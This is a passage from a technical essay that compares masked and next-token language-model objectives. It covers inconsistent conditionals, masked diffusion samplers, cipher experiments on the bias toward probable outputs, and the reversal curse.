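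If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 after "brown" and 0.1 after "white", the odds of "cat" are 9 and 1/9, and their ratio is 81. If the same model gives "brown" a probability of 0.5 before either animal, the odds ratio in that direction is 1, and no joint distribution has both ratios.

These conditionals don define a single distribution for a sampler to draw from. If the sampler keeps replacing the two words in turn and stops after replacing the animal, it produces "brown cat" 45% of the time. If it stops after replacing the colour, it produces "brown cat" 25% of the time. A sampler that picks a word to replace at random produces "brown cat" 35% of the time in the long run. In that case "cat" follows "brown" with a probability of 0.7, although the model never produced that probability.

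Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, count the free numbers for a text of $L$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$. A joint distribution has $V^L - 1$, while the single-word conditionals have

$$L\,(V^L - V^{L-1})$$

which is almost $L$ times as many when the vocabulary is large. A next-token predictor specifies exactly $V^L - 1$, so its left-to-right predictions cannot contradict each other, even before training.

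Perfect training would remove the contradictions from a masked model too. The masked-word loss is lowest when the model outputs the true conditionals of real text, which agree with each other because they come from one joint distribution. The contradictions therefore come from imperfect training, which the masked objective allows to produce conflicting conditionals but the chain rule behind next-token prediction does not. "New Angeles" is a different kind of error, because a perfectly trained model would still produce it if the sampler filled both blanks at once.

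Actual models produce conditional probabilities that are considerably inconsistent with each other. Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a better-trained successor to BERT, on 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" in the same sentence. They calculated what each conditional probability should be from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's output. The logarithms differed by 0.84 on average for the smaller version and 0.79 for the larger, which means that one probability was typically more than twice the other. In one example, the calculated value was above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The researchers admit that they chose the word pairs in a somewhat unprincipled way, so the exact averages should not carry much weight.

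Contradictions can also change a model's answers. UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained with several kinds of masking, answers multiple-choice questions by filling in a blank at the end. Young and colleagues presented the same questions with different parts masked and gave the model the masked words separately, so it always had the same information. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, two such versions of a question led to different answers 14% of the time.

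*ConTestS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) compared the joint probabilities that models assign when they fill two adjacent blanks in either order. In all 18 models tested on Wikipedia text, one order gave systematically higher probabilities than the other. For the seven masked models, the typical difference was close to zero but varied widely from pair to pair, and with up to 200,000 pairs per model, even a tiny bias is statistically significant. The other eleven models, which generate text token by token and were prompted to fill in the blanks, were less consistent than the masked models. The guarantee that Young and colleagues describe therefore covers a next-token predictor only while it predicts from left to right.

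### Writing from an almost empty page

BERT's training hides about 15% of the tokens, or six in a text of forty. A sampler that generates forty tokens from scratch starts with forty masks, an input unlike anything in training.

The low masking rate also affects what the model learns. If training masks each word with a probability of 0.15, it masks both words of "New York" only about 2% of the time. When it masks only one, the other usually reveals the answer. The model therefore gets a lot of practice completing "New" with "York" but little practice choosing which city to mention. Early in a text, when few words are in place, a writer mostly has to make choices of this kind.

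*BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (Wang and Cho, 2019) used Gibbs sampling to avoid filling the masks independently. The sampler started with forty masks, chose a position at random, drew a word for it from BERT's 100 most probable candidates, and repeated this many times, so later draws could replace early ones. Three people rated each of 100 samples for fluency on a four-point scale. The averages were 2.65 for the smaller BERT, 2.37 for the larger one and 2.80 for OpenAI's first GPT, which is about the same size as the smaller BERT. By a rough calculation from the reported spread, GPT's lead over the larger BERT is more than four standard errors, but its lead over the smaller BERT is less than two and could be chance.

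GPT's samples were more fluent on average than BERT's. They were also much more predictable to a separate language model trained on Wikipedia, with a perplexity of 154, compared with 279 and 331 for samples from the two BERTs. But real sentences from novels had a perplexity of 314 under the same model, so a high value does not mean that a text is bad. GPT's samples were also repetitive, scoring 40 on a measure of how much samples overlap with each other. BERT's samples were about as varied as human writing, with scores of about 10 for both models and between 10 and 13 for real text.

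Wang and Cho justified their sampler by arguing that BERT defines a joint distribution after all, which one gets by multiplying the conditionals of all the words and rescaling the products to add up to 1. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) treats this as an optional assumption about BERT, and it doesn't seem to be a good one. On the adjacent words that Torroba Hennigen and Kim hid, the smaller BERT's perplexity under this distribution was 126.1, even worse than under independent filling. Samuel's *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) illustrates the problem with multiplying such conditionals. The word "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" consists of nine tokens, each almost certain given the other eight, so the product of their conditionals makes the whole word look millions of times more probable than "super".

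Random Gibbs sampling doesn't depend on that argument. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) shows that a sampler which keeps choosing positions at random settles on a single distribution even if the conditionals disagree, as in the brown cat example. The resulting sentences closely matched real text in vocabulary and syntax, and people rated them more natural than sentences produced by the alternative methods. BERT can therefore generate ordinary single sentences with enough revision.

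Samuel used a simpler method to generate text from left to right with DeBERTa, another successor to BERT, without retraining it. DeBERTa needs a marker for the end of the text, but when that marker comes right after a single mask, the model tends to finish the sentence immediately. Samuel therefore put three masks before the marker, the longest run of masks in DeBERTa's training, then repeatedly filled the first mask and added a new one.

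DeBERTa and a version of GPT-3 of about the same size were each given a few worked examples before every question. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks in which DeBERTa ranked given answers, it averaged 69.6% against GPT-3's 60.0%. It did worse than GPT-3 on tasks where it had to write the answer. It scored 15.0 against 24.9 at translation, measured by overlap with human translations, and 17.9% against 32.1% at answering trivia questions from memory.

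That pattern fits the idea that masked models write poorly, but Samuel offers other explanations. DeBERTa's training text was mostly English and much smaller than GPT-3's, which would hurt translation. Its weakness at trivia may come from how the objective affects memorization. A masked model can often find a hidden fact in the surrounding text, so training puts less pressure on it to store the fact.

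### The same recipe with two objectives

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, removed most of these differences. Their Ettin models come in pairs, each with an encoder that restores masked tokens and a decoder that predicts the next token. The two models in a pair are the same size, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, and were trained on the same data with almost the same settings. As with BERT and GPT, only the encoder uses context from both sides, so attention differs along with the objective. The masking rate was 30% for most of training and 15% at the end.

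The researchers tested the encoders on ten generative tasks with Samuel's three masks. The decoder's lead grew with model size, from 1.3 points at 17 million parameters to 3.3 at 150 million and 8.3 at 1 billion. They then continued training each model on the other's objective, using about 2.5% as much text as the original training. The table gives the largest models' results as percentages. TriviaQA asks for written answers to trivia questions, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another.

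| Model with 1 billion parameters | Average of generative tasks | TriviaQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 59.0 | 29.3 | 89.9 |
| Encoder | 50.7 | 7.6 | 91.8 |
| Encoder retrained as a decoder | 52.2 | 13.1 | 90.5 |
| Decoder retrained as an encoder | 52.5 | 14.9 | 89.0 |

Retraining the encoder closed less than a fifth of the gap in the average. A short period of next-token training might have helped more if the encoder had only lacked a suitable way of producing text, so the two objectives probably left different things in the weights. Results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems that require a written solution, also suggest this. The original decoder solved 32.0% of them and the retrained encoder 18.9%. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, the retrained encoder scored 37.0% and the original decoder 27.0%.

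Retraining was brief, however, and the encoder also had to adapt to working without the words on the right. The average is also not a very direct measure of writing, because most of the ten tasks ask a model to choose between given answers. On one of them, HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending for a passage. The Ettin decoder beat the encoder on this task by 62.9% to 52.3%, whereas Samuel's DeBERTa beat GPT-3 by 62.5% to 54.9%. The models differ in many ways, but the scoring also differed. Samuel ranked each ending using words on both sides of every blank, while Weller and colleagues used the left-to-right method throughout. Part of the encoder's deficit may therefore come from scoring that doesn't use its main strength, predicting a word from the context on both sides.

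### Masked diffusion

The Ettin encoders still learned at a low masking rate. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, changed the rate, the weighting of the loss and the sampler together. Their model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. For every training text, a masking rate $t$ is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each token becomes a mask with probability $t$. The loss is

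$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M_t} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_t)\right]$$

where $M_t$ is the set of masked positions, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the text with its masks, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ stands for the average over masking rates and random choices of masks.

Under this scheme, texts that are almost entirely masked are normal training examples. A forty-token text is fully masked about 1 time in 41, compared with about 1 in $10^{33}$ if each token had a fixed 15% chance of being masked.

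The factor $1/t$ relates the loss to the probability of the whole text. For "New York", a perfect model has a loss of 1.39 nats when the mask covers both words and 0 when it covers one. At masking rate $t$, the mask covers both words with probability $t^2$, so the expected weighted loss is $1.39\,t$. Its average over all rates is 0.69, which equals the negative logarithm of the pair's true probability, one half.

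For an imperfect model, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log of the probability that the model produces the text by filling one blank at a time in random order. The bound is exact if all orders give the text the same probability. Conditional distributions that contradict each other loosen the bound, so the loss penalizes contradictions but doesn't rule them out.

To write an answer, LLaDA starts with a block of masks and predicts all of them at once. The sampler keeps some of the predictions, turns the rest back into masks and runs the model again. In theory it should choose at random which ones to keep, but keeping those with the highest probability works better in practice. The number of steps is adjustable, and setting it to the number of tokens makes the sampler fill one mask at a time, which avoids the "New Angeles" problem.

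Nie and colleagues also trained next-token predictors on the same data as LLaDA. The two kinds of model had the same architecture and settings at 1 billion parameters, but differed slightly in size at larger scales. As computation increased, LLaDA's overall performance on six tasks kept pace with that of the next-token predictors. It did better on MMLU and GSM8K and worse on a test of everyday physical reasoning. It also did well at recalling lines of poetry in reverse order. An earlier study by several of the same researchers found that masked diffusion needed 16 times as much computation to reach the same likelihood. They reply that likelihood is an indirect guide to performance on tasks, and that for a diffusion model it is only a bound. This is a fair defence of LLaDA's usefulness, but it leaves open whether masked diffusion learns the distribution of text as efficiently as next-token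 prediction does.

The strongest model of this kind trained from scratch is iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many as LLaDA. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token predictor trained on 18 trillion tokens. iLLaDA led by 70.9% to 66.6% on the four general benchmarks, but trailed by 57.0% to 60.1% on the four that require written solutions in maths and code.

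After instruction training, iLLaDA scored 67.1% and Qwen2.5 scored 77.1%, with the largest gaps in maths and code. Nie and colleagues believe this is mainly because Qwen2.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning and iLLaDA had not. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fully matched.

Larger diffusion models provide weaker evidence about masked training because they begin as next-token predictors. According to *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026), LLaDA 2.0 reached 100 billion parameters by converting such a model. Google's DiffusionGemma also began as a next-token predictor, Gemma 4, and converting it took less than 10% of the tokens used in the original training (Thakoor, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). DiffusionGemma still writes from left to right almost as well as it did before the conversion.

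### The cost of filling blanks in parallel

Diffusion models are attractive mainly because they are fast, and they are fast because they fill several blanks in one run. DiffusionGemma works on blocks of 256 tokens and produces about 20 tokens per run, or about 1,500 tokens a second on a single high-end chip. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, report up to four times the usual speed. But whenever a sampler fills in several words in one run, it again risks mismatches such as "New Angeles". *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the loss of quality in parallel decoding to the assumption that the words are independent.

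A cautious sampler fills only the blanks where the model is nearly certain. *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that such samplers often keep accuracy high but are much slower, and proposes a rule that accounts for interactions between words. This rule is faster, and its accuracy is close to the cautious sampler's.

Azangulov and colleagues test for dependence directly. Their sampler proposes a word for every blank, reveals half of the proposals to the model and checks whether its predictions for the other half change. If "New" is among the revealed words, the prediction for the next blank shifts from an even split to "York", so the sampler fills that blank in a later step. For $m$ blanks, the sampler needs about $\log_2 m$ runs, each splitting the blanks differently, to find a group it can safely fill together. On an instruction-following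 benchmark, it was up to 16% more accurate than other samplers, including one that fills a single blank at a time.

Better samplers have not yet removed the trade-off between speed and quality. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still finds that next-token predictors produce the best samples, though slowly. It measures quality by perplexity under another next-token predictor, which may favour text from models of the same kind. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that a diffusion model's text improves when the sampler takes more steps, but this takes more time. There is also room to improve without the extra time. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) estimates what an ideal sampler could do with the same model and finds that current methods fall well short.

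### Objective, masking rate and sampler

The sampler causes errors like "New Angeles". They would occur even with a perfect model, and they disappear when the sampler fills one blank at a time.

But a careful sampler alone does not make BERT-type models write as well as next-token predictors, as the Ettin pairs show most clearly. The remaining gap in those pairs could come from attention to both sides or from the masked objective with its low masking rate. LLaDA also attends to both sides, and it performed about as well as next-token predictors trained on the same data. Attention is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap, and the objective is the more likely cause.

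The masking rate is part of the objective because it determines how often each kind of prediction counts in the average loss, much as the arrangement of the batches did for the floor plans. Poor writing is therefore a blind spot specific to masked training at a low, fixed rate, not to masked prediction in general. This is an inference from two separate comparisons, since LLaDA changed the rate, the weighting and the sampler at once. A cleaner test would train an Ettin encoder at random masking rates and keep everything else the same, including the left-to-right sampler.

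Contradictory conditionals are probably a smaller part of the problem. LLaDA writes far better than BERT, even though its design does not rule them out either. Researchers have measured how often masked models' conditionals contradict each other, but not how much worse this makes their text.

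## Why next-token predictors favour probable answers

Next-token predictors avoid the sampling problems of masked models because the chain rule gives them a probability for every string. But those probabilities also affect tasks where they should be irrelevant. For example, an enciphered message has only one correct solution, but McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective that language models would do worse when that solution was an improbable string. They call such traces of next-word training "embers of autoregression".

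### Bayes' rule and uncertain computation

In a shift cipher, every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "their owl" becomes "gurve bjy" and "their own" becomes "gurve bja". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence $x$ that ends in "gurve bjy". By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two endings are

$$\frac{P(\text{owl}\mid x)}{P(\text{own}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{owl})}{P(x\mid \text{own})}\times\frac{P(\text{owl})}{P(\text{own})}$$

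The first fraction on the right is the evidence, which measures how much better the enciphered text fits "owl" than "own". The second is the prior odds, which measure how common the ending "owl" is relative to "own" before seeing the enciphered text.

For a perfect decoder, $P(x \mid \text{own})$ is zero because "own" cannot produce "bjy", so the prior makes no difference. A neural network's computation is less certain. If its evidence favours "owl" 10 to 1, but "own" is 100 times more common at the end of such a sentence, the odds of "owl" against "own" are $10 \times 1/100 = 1/10$, which is 10 to 1 in favour of "own". A model that always outputs the most probable word will get this sentence wrong every time. It needs evidence stronger than 100 to 1 to get it right.

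Training rewards favouring probable answers. Suppose the training text contains 100 enciphered "own"s for every "owl", and the network identifies the last letter correctly ten times out of eleven. If it always followed its reading of the letter, it would be wrong 9% of the time. If it always answered "own", it would get every "owl" wrong but make errors only 1% of the time. When the computation is this unreliable, relying on the prior gives the fewest errors on ordinary text.

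The equation describes the answers expected from a good predictor, however it arrives at them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate the evidence and the prior separately.

The effect should be largest when the evidence is moderately strong. A model that decodes almost perfectly does not need the prior. If a model can hardly decode, it should produce common strings that are mostly unrelated to the message, as GPT-4 did with a shift of 10. Its answers included a version of the quick brown fox sentence and the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. They were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct solution, compared with 3.4 for a shift of 13. A test can therefore miss the effect if it is much too hard or much too easy.

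The prompt can also change which strings are probable. When decoding a cipher with a shift of 2, GPT-4 turned "This decision was influenced" into "This decryption was engineered". "Decryption" is a rarer word than "decision", but it is likely after instructions about a cipher.

### The probability of the task, the output and the input

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They distinguished between the probability of the task (how often it occurs in internet text), the probability of the correct output, and the probability of the input. The table gives some of GPT-4's accuracies as percentages. Pig Latin is a word game that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay".

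| What varies | Task | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decoding a shift of 1, or of 2 | 82 | 2 |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80 | 32 |
| Output | Decoding a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Output | Reversing the order of words | 97 | 53 |
| Output | Turning Pig Latin into English | 83 | 28 |
| Input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21 | 11 |
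| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99 | 23 |

Task probability matters because a common task gives the model more practice. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three that occur most often online, and below 3% on all the others. Difficulty can't explain this, since a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3. On a control task, sorting numbers, GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which texts mention about equally often. Sensitivity to task probability is weak evidence about next-token prediction in particular, because almost any learner does better at what it has practised.

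Input probability had a weaker and less consistent effect than output probability. It did not significantly affect GPT-4's performance on reversal, Pig Latin or forming acronyms. McCoy and colleagues expected it to matter only when a task requires the model to have seen the specific input before, as with recalling birthdays, since no rule leads from a name to a date.

A shift of 13 also allows a direct comparison between improbable inputs and improbable outputs. Encoding and decoding are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice restores the original text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences but encoded only 21% of them, so it did worse when the improbable string was the output than when it was the input.

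### The controls in the cipher test

To vary the output, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from an online news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a second set, they replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length in letters and tokens, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For a third, they shuffled the words within each sentence of the second set, leaving only the first and last in place.

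An older model, GPT-2, was used to check that the three sets differed in probability while their enciphered versions were about equally improbable. The prompt always stated the shift and included a worked example. Lack of spelling knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words that it receives as single tokens.

The drop from 51% to 13% is about six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The scoring magnifies the drop because one wrong letter fails the whole sentence, so a moderate bias at each word is enough to produce it. If errors on different words were independent, a ten-word sentence would be correct 51% of the time at 93.5% accuracy per word, and 13% of the time at 81.5%.

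GPT-4 having memorised the enciphered forms of common words but not rarer ones may well have contributed to the cipher result. It cannot explain why accuracy also fell from 97% to 53% on reversal, where the model only has to copy words already in the prompt.

The errors themselves are better evidence for the Bayesian account. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each probable sentence to a similar but unlikely one. In one case, the correct answer included a need to collaborate with "otters", but GPT-4 wrote "others". Both models produced the original, more plausible sentence more often than the correct one. A general weakness at decoding would also have lowered accuracy, but it would not have produced these particular mistakes so regularly.

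### Working out the letters first

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. If the failure came only from answering too quickly, writing down each decoded letter should remove it. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), using seven-letter strings, each two tokens long, that ranged from the most probable, such as "mariner", to the least probable, such as "xcbrouw".

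GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy across the shifts when it wrote out the steps, and scored zero on most of them when it didn't. It was nearly perfect on the same task with numbers in place of letters. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, and something about producing text lowered its accuracy.

Because the steps are visible, we can compare the letters GPT-4 worked out with the word it gave as its answer. Each row in this table covers 100 words.

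| Shift and type of word | All letters correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 53 |
| 4, improbable | 21 | 8 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 70 |
| 13, improbable | 16 | 26 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 worked out the letters equally well for probable and improbable words. The whole 44-point gap arose in the last step, when it joined the letters into an answer. With a shift of 4, it gave the right answer after wrong letters for 34 of the probable words but only 1 of the improbable ones. It also gave a wrong answer after correct letters for 14 improbable words and 7 probable ones. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that works out S, T, A and Z and then answers "STAY".

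Factors other than the prior also affect accuracy. GPT-4 recovered from wrong letters more often with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, even when the word was improbable. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that it had memorised some mappings for the shift of 13, which is more common, and could use them as a second way to reach the answer. Accuracy also fell as the shift required more steps, counted in the shorter direction, as expected if each step can go wrong. In a regression, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps each had a significant independent effect.

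### Training for reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't change the model's training. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems using a chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the same tests, leaving out those with many examples because the model was expensive to run.

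o1 scored 92% on shift ciphers with the most probable solutions and 47% on those with the least probable. Both scores are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 points compared with 38. Users can't see o1's chain of thought, only the number of tokens it used. On all four tasks in which output probability varied, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable.

Task frequency affected o1 much less than it affected earlier models. When asked to form an acronym from the second letters of a list of words, o1 was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Task frequency still made a difference on harder items. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers that shift letters by 12 and by 13 equally well when the solution was probable, but did worse with 12 when the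 solution was improbable.

So reasoning training seems to have made the computation much more reliable, but not reliable enough to override the prior. McCoy and colleagues propose two places where the bias could enter. It could affect the text of the chain as the model writes it, as it does in GPT-4, or it could affect the choice between possible chains, if o1 favours those that end in a plausible answer.

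Two other reasoning models provide some evidence for the second possibility, because their chains are visible. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to decode nonsense words. The objection that the result was not English recurred in both models' chains. DeepSeek-R1 solved the single example it received, after a long chain. QwQ-32B often reached its token limit without giving an answer. If o1's hidden chains contain similar doubts, they would help explain why it uses more tokens on improbable answers.

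### Newer models

The accuracies from 2023 and 2024 do not reflect what current models can do. General-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers in autumn 2026. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter written on Napoleon's orders. The letter had gone unsolved for more than 200 years, and decoding it took six hours.

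The gap may remain despite these successes. A historical letter is meaningful text, so its solution is a fairly probable string, which a bias toward probable strings helps the model find. Testing whether the gap remains requires giving the same model messages in the same cipher, some with probable solutions and some with improbable ones.

In December 2024, Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers, using 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o decoded 100% of the English texts and 28% of the nonsense texts with a shift of 3, 80% and 40% with a shift of 6, and 68% and 32% with a shift of 9. Musawi and Lu attribute the differences to memorisation of training data. This is convincing for the shift of 3, because GPT-4o did better with that shift than with the others on English words but not on nonsense words. Memorised mappings are a less likely explanation for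 the gaps of 40 and 36 points with the rarer shifts, which a prior in favour of English would also produce.

*Rashid* (2026) asks GPT-5.1 to decipher text in languages other than English and then translate it into English. It reports that the model consistently mistook Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French originals for English. If the model could extract little from the cipher, English was a sensible guess because it is so common in training text.

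*Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that better instructions help most with the less common shifts and also help weaker reasoning models, such as a low-effort version of o3-mini. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight recent models on two sets of probability problems. Average accuracy was 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Disguising the familiar wording of a problem lowered average accuracy by more than 20%. This fits a pull toward familiar answers, but counterintuitive problems may also be harder in themselves.

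None of these 2026 experiments compares probable and improbable solutions of the same cipher, so it remains open whether the newest models still show the gap. The prior itself has not gone away. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a set of sentence pairs with controlled word frequency, shows that every base model tested gives grammatical sentences a lower probability per word when their words are rarer, as a good predictor should. It is unclear whether the computation has become strong enough to override this prior.

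A new test would have to be hard enough for current models to make mistakes, for example by using long messages or unfamiliar ciphers. Counting tokens would help too, since o1 used more of them on some rare tasks even where its accuracy was nearly perfect. The model should not have access to code, because a program's output doesn't depend on how common the solution is, and all the decoding programs GPT-4o wrote for Musawi and Lu were correct.

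*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) suggests a way to measure a prior on its own. The experiment prompts a model to identify which shift produced a string of random letters. No shift fits random letters better than another, so the likelihood in Bayes' rule is the same for all 26 candidates, and any consistent preference in the answers comes from the prior. A similar experiment could measure a prior over solutions.

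### Next-token prediction or text frequency

The argument from Bayes' rule applies to any system that has learned which strings are common and cannot compute the answer with certainty, regardless of the order in which it predicts words. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) treats next-token and masked diffusion training as two ways of fitting a model to the distribution of a text collection by maximum likelihood. If that is right, masked models should also favour probable answers.

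Language models learn how common words are, whether they are trained to predict the next token or to fill in masked ones. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) finds that the constants BERT and GPT-2 add in their output layers are related to word frequency. Schick and Schütze (2019), in *Rare Words*, found that how well BERT understands a word depends heavily on how often the word occurs. In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the average confidence of LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, rises from 68% for tokens that occur between 10 and 100 times in a dataset to 88% for those that occur more than 100,000 times.

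These findings make it likely that masked models would show the same gap, but they don't demonstrate it, because they concern single words rather than whole answers like those in the cipher test. Greater confidence in common tokens may also be justified, since words like "the" are often easy to predict from context.

People show a similar bias without having been trained on either loss. They read probable sentences more easily, and McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. People are also more likely to accept an argument as valid if they agree with its conclusion, and Ku and colleagues point out that language models have the same bias. McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their own tasks. They expect that people would be better than language models at ignoring probability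 when a task has a fixed rule, but would probably still misread "owl" as "own" sometimes.

Predicting from left to right could still make the bias stronger. Suppose the solution to a cipher contains the phrase "collaborate with otters, seals and dolphins". A next-token predictor has to write "otters" before it has written "seals" and "dolphins", which would make the word more plausible. If it writes "others" instead, it can't go back, and the mistake becomes part of the context for the rest of the sentence. A masked model could fill in "seals" and "dolphins" first, which would make "otters" more probable than "others". This difference between the models should disappear when "seals" and "dolphins" come before "otters" in the sentence. Comparing the two word orders would therefore separate an effect of left-to-right prediction from a general preference for common strings.

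There is some evidence that the training objective can change how well a model recovers rare words, even when the text stays the same. *GRAFT* (2026) studies a diffusion language model that adds noise to word vectors instead of masking words. Its shared network feeds two output parts, a denoising head trained to remove the noise and a decoding head trained to identify the word. Given the same noisy versions of 96 documents, the denoising head lost rare words that the decoding head could still recover.

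The denoising head probably loses rare words because it in effect averages over the candidate words. If a common word has a probability of 0.7 and a rare one 0.3, the average lies closer to the common word, and the rare one is lost. A head that outputs separate probabilities keeps the rare word at 0.3. Consistent with this explanation, the probability of the strongest competitor predicted whether a rare word would be lost, and in 31.8% of losses that competitor replaced it. Since the two heads share a network and an input, the main difference is their objectives. But neither objective is next-token prediction, so the result shows only that the objective can affect whether rare words are kept.

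To test the effect of next-token prediction itself, researchers would need a matched comparison with masked diffusion. They could then teach both models the same ciphers from the same examples and test them on probable and improbable solutions. Existing studies come close to such a matched comparison. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) keeps the architecture and data pipeline fixed and varies how the model breaks up the joint distribution. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also matches the number of training steps, the batch size and the optimiser. Only 3.3% of its next-token model's 1,000 generated texts had a unique opening, compared with 93.4% for the masked model, whose texts were less fluent. The next-token model may favour common openings more strongly, but the two models also generate text by different procedures, which could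 affect the result.

The comparison would have to account for overall accuracy. If the masked model were worse at ciphers, it could show a larger gap because its evidence was weaker, or a smaller one because it failed at everything. Researchers could control for this by training the models to the same accuracy on sentences of medium probability.

Researchers could also vary the text by training models on a second collection in which "owl" and "own" trade places wherever they occur. If these models turned "own" into "owl", text frequency would determine the direction of the error. Any remaining difference between the two objectives would then be due to the objective's effect on the strength of the error. Frequency and objective are compatible explanations, since a model can favour common strings only if its training leads it to learn which ones are common.

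Present evidence links the failure to learning the probabilities of text, but nobody has shown that it is specific to predicting the next token. An objective-specific blind spot must be predictable from the objective and must shrink when only the objective changes. McCoy and colleagues predicted this failure from the objective, but the second condition is untested. The results for o1 don't settle this, because its reasoning training was added to next-token training and also changed the amount of computation.

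### When the tendency helps

A preference for probable strings is useful when the input or the computation contains errors and the intended message is ordinary. For example, it lets a model correct typing errors. In the experiments by Prabhakar and colleagues, it probably helped GPT-4 reach many correct answers despite errors in its own steps. With a shift of 4, 34 of the 53 correct answers for probable words came after those steps had produced an incorrect set of letters.

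The prior is even more useful when the key to a cipher is unknown. A message in a shift cipher has 25 possible solutions besides the text itself, and a codebreaker can recognise the right one only by whether it makes sense. The codebreaker therefore relies mostly on the prior, and a solver that gave every string the same probability could not choose between the candidates.

Favouring probable answers does harm when the exact string matters and the context does little to determine it, as with names, passwords and serial numbers. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of decryption problems, finds that all the models it tests often get names wrong under two of its ciphers, one of which only swaps pairs of letters. A wrong name can fit the sentence as well as the right one, so a reader may not notice the mistake.

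## Facts learned in one direction and the reversal curse

Nobody has yet tested the preference for probable answers by changing only the training objective. Researchers have come closer with another failure of next-token predictors. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A", although a reader can infer the second from the first. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and tested it with facts that no model could have seen before.

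### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate fictitious names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and paired them to make facts. They presented 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders, so that models could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of these and then tested it on the one-directional facts with newly worded prompts.

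The largest GPT-3 model could recall the facts only in the order of the training text. On description-first facts, it produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time and the right description from the name 0.1% of the time. On name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse. The correct name was no more probable after its description than a random name from the collection, so the model had not learned even a weak association in reverse. The same was true in all twelve fine-tuning runs, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. By the standard D'Amour and colleagues propose, a failure this uniform suggests a structural cause.

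When the prompt contained a fact, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly 97% to 100% of the time after three worked examples. The reversal curse therefore concerns recall from trained weights, and can occur even in a model that reliably infers "B is A" when the prompt states "A is B".

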